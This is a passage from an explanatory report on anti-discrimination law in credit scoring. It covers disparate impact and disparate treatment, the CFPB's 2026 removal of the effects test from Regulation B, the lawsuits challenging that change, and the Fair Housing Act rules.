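The law is less certain when a lender trains several models without race and then uses data on race to choose the one with the smallest gap between groups. No applicant's score depends on that person's race, but race influenced the choice of model. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), an employment case, the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out the results of a promotion exam because too few Black candidates had passed. Opponents of choosing models this way can compare it to the city's decision. Defenders can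 answer that the lender is designing a test in advance rather than taking results away from people who have already passed.

The rules for age are looser. A lender may include age in a statistically sound scoring system if it treats applicants aged 62 or over at least as well as younger ones. It may also use one scorecard for people in their twenties or younger and another for everyone else. The CFPB does not count this as scoring age. So a lender can correct a score that underestimates how likely older applicants are to repay, but it cannot lower their scores because of their age if the model overestimates it.

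Regulation B also limits lenders' use of group averages when they assess some kinds of income. A lender that considers income from part-time work, alimony, a pension or public assistance has to judge how reliable that income is from the applicant's own circumstances, not from statistics about people with the same kind of income.

European Union law bars insurers from pricing by sex even when they have good data on how men and women differ, just as US law bars lenders from doing so even with good repayment data. A 2004 EU directive made an exception where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk, but the EU's Court of Justice struck down that exception in the *Test-Achats* case of 2011.

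### Disparate impact and creditworthiness

The Supreme Court established disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a case about employment. A disparate-impact claim in lending traditionally had three stages:

1. The applicant shows that a neutral policy has a disproportionate effect on a protected group.
2. The lender shows that the policy meets a legitimate business need.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that another policy would meet the need as well with less disparity.

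*CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes the last two parts of this test as they stood in the old commentary. The commentary gave the example of a lender that required a minimum income for an overdraft. This rule could exclude women and minority applicants more often than others, but it would probably be lawful if the lender could show that income was related to creditworthiness for that amount of credit.

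Repayment data therefore matter mainly at the second stage, where the lender has to show that the characteristic it uses predicts repayment. This is different from showing that every group's borrowers repay at the same rate.

In the example with 2,000 applicants, a single cut-off of 0.75 accepts 86% of group 1 and 54% of group 2. The lender can justify this clear disparity by showing that it expects to lose money on anyone below the cut-off. A lender that accepted only people *above* 0.75 would accept 70% and 30%. It would have more trouble justifying the disparity, because an applicant could point out that also accepting people at exactly 0.75 would reduce it without lowering expected profit.

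Equalising repayment rates would increase the disparity that the first stage measures. If the lender raises group 2's repayment rate to 87.8%, it accepts 86% of group 1 and 31% of group 2. A lender that did this to look fair would also commit disparate treatment.

### Whether equal default rates rule out disparate impact

R Street's article argues that regulators should consider default rates when they assess claims of disparate impact. On this view, if minority borrowers default as often as others, the lender has applied the same standard to everyone, and any difference in refusal rates reflects risk.

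The lender that scores people by area is a counterexample. Its accepted applicants default at a rate of 15% in both groups, and the two groups' rejected applicants would also have defaulted at equal rates. But its neutral policy rejects 80% of group 2 and 20% of group 1, and an available alternative would reduce the disparity and more than double its profit. This would be a strong disparate-impact claim, but comparing default rates would not reveal it.

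The argument confuses default rates among people who got loans with disparate impact, which concerns a policy's effect on everyone who applied. It also relies on Becker's test, which was a test for prejudice, and a plaintiff does not have to prove prejudice to show disparate impact. A gap in default rates would not establish a claim either, since a single cut-off that the lender can fully justify will usually produce such a gap.

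If a lender's score predicts default accurately at every level and in every group, that is good evidence for the lender's defence at the second stage. The applicant could still win at the third stage by identifying information that the lender should have used.

### How examiners look for unequal treatment

When federal examiners look for disparate treatment, they mostly compare applications rather than repayment. The bank regulators' joint *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures* (2009) direct them to marginal applications. Lenders have little discretion over applicants whose records are excellent or hopeless. Discrimination is more likely with applicants in between, for whom an employee can overlook a late payment, ask for one more document or suggest a smaller loan.

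The examiner starts with refused applicants from the protected group who came closest to qualifying, and compares them with accepted applicants from the other group who barely qualified. If a refused applicant was at least as well qualified as an accepted one, the examiner asks the lender to explain. The same comparison can show whether employees helped some applicants more than others.

Economists who study marginal borrowers look at the same part of the distribution as examiners, but they use repayment outcomes, while examiners compare what the lender knew when it decided. The examiners' method can include people who never received a loan. It also fits the law, which concerns how a lender treated an applicant, not whether its prediction came true. But it depends on recorded qualifications. If those records understate one group's risk, as they appear to do for Black mortgage applicants,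 a lender could pass an outcome test at the margin and still fail the examiner's comparison.

### The federal rules in late 2026

Until July 2026, Regulation B recognised disparate impact under the name "effects test". The Federal Reserve, which then wrote the regulation, added the test in 1977. The text of ECOA does not mention the test, so the Federal Reserve relied on House and Senate reports. The Senate's 1976 report said that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices" and should use *Griggs* as a guide.

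The CFPB removed the test in a rule published on 22 April 2026. It argues that the Supreme Court looks at the wording of each anti-discrimination law to decide whether that law allows disparate-impact claims, and that ECOA lacks the references to effects found in laws that do allow them (CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026)). The change also followed an April 2025 executive order that set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The agency received about 64,500 comments on its proposal and adopted it unchanged.

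The new rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The official commentary now states that ECOA prohibits neutral practices only if they are proxies for a protected characteristic and were designed or applied "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people on that basis (CFPB).

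The legal outcome for the lender that scores by area now depends on why it chose that method. Its policy is still illegal if it meant to exclude group 2, but no longer violates Regulation B if it was only careless. Repayment data would be identical in the two cases. The profit the lender gave up might help prove intent, since a business rarely ignores useful information it already has.

The rule also narrows the exception for special purpose credit programmes, one of the few that let lenders consider a person's group. These programmes lend to people who would otherwise probably not get credit, or would get it on worse terms. For-profit lenders could previously limit such a programme to members of a particular race or sex, but the CFPB now forbids this (CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*).

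The CFPB expects lenders' compliance costs to fall but says it lacks the data to estimate by how much. GAO reports that the CFPB also acknowledges that some consumers may face "reduced legal protections" or greater barriers to credit.

Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026, arguing that ECOA itself permits disparate-impact claims and that an agency cannot remove them. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and both sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor (2026)). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second in federal court in Boston on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer (2026)).

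The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows these claims. The congressional reports support the challengers, but the wording of the statute supports the CFPB. Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog, predicts that the case will reach the Supreme Court and says the conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB. Even if the CFPB loses, ECOA protects lenders from liability for following an official rule in good faith before a court strikes it down.

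The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages, and the law is more settled under that Act. The Supreme Court held in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) that the Act allows disparate-impact claims. HUD had adopted a regulation in 2013 that recognized these claims and set out what each side has to prove (HUD (2026)).

In January 2026 HUD proposed to delete that regulation, along with a sentence elsewhere in its rules stating that a practice can be a violation because of its discriminatory effect, even without intent to discriminate (Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD proposes to remove its Fair Housing Act disparate impact rule* (2026)). HUD does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December. Deleting the regulation would remove HUD's account of how to prove a claim but would not overturn the Supreme Court's decision.

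On 17 September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance that they would continue to enforce federal and state civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). A mortgage lender that scores applicants by area without intending to discriminate can therefore still face a federal disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act. A credit-card company that does the same faces much less risk under federal law, but may face a claim under state law.
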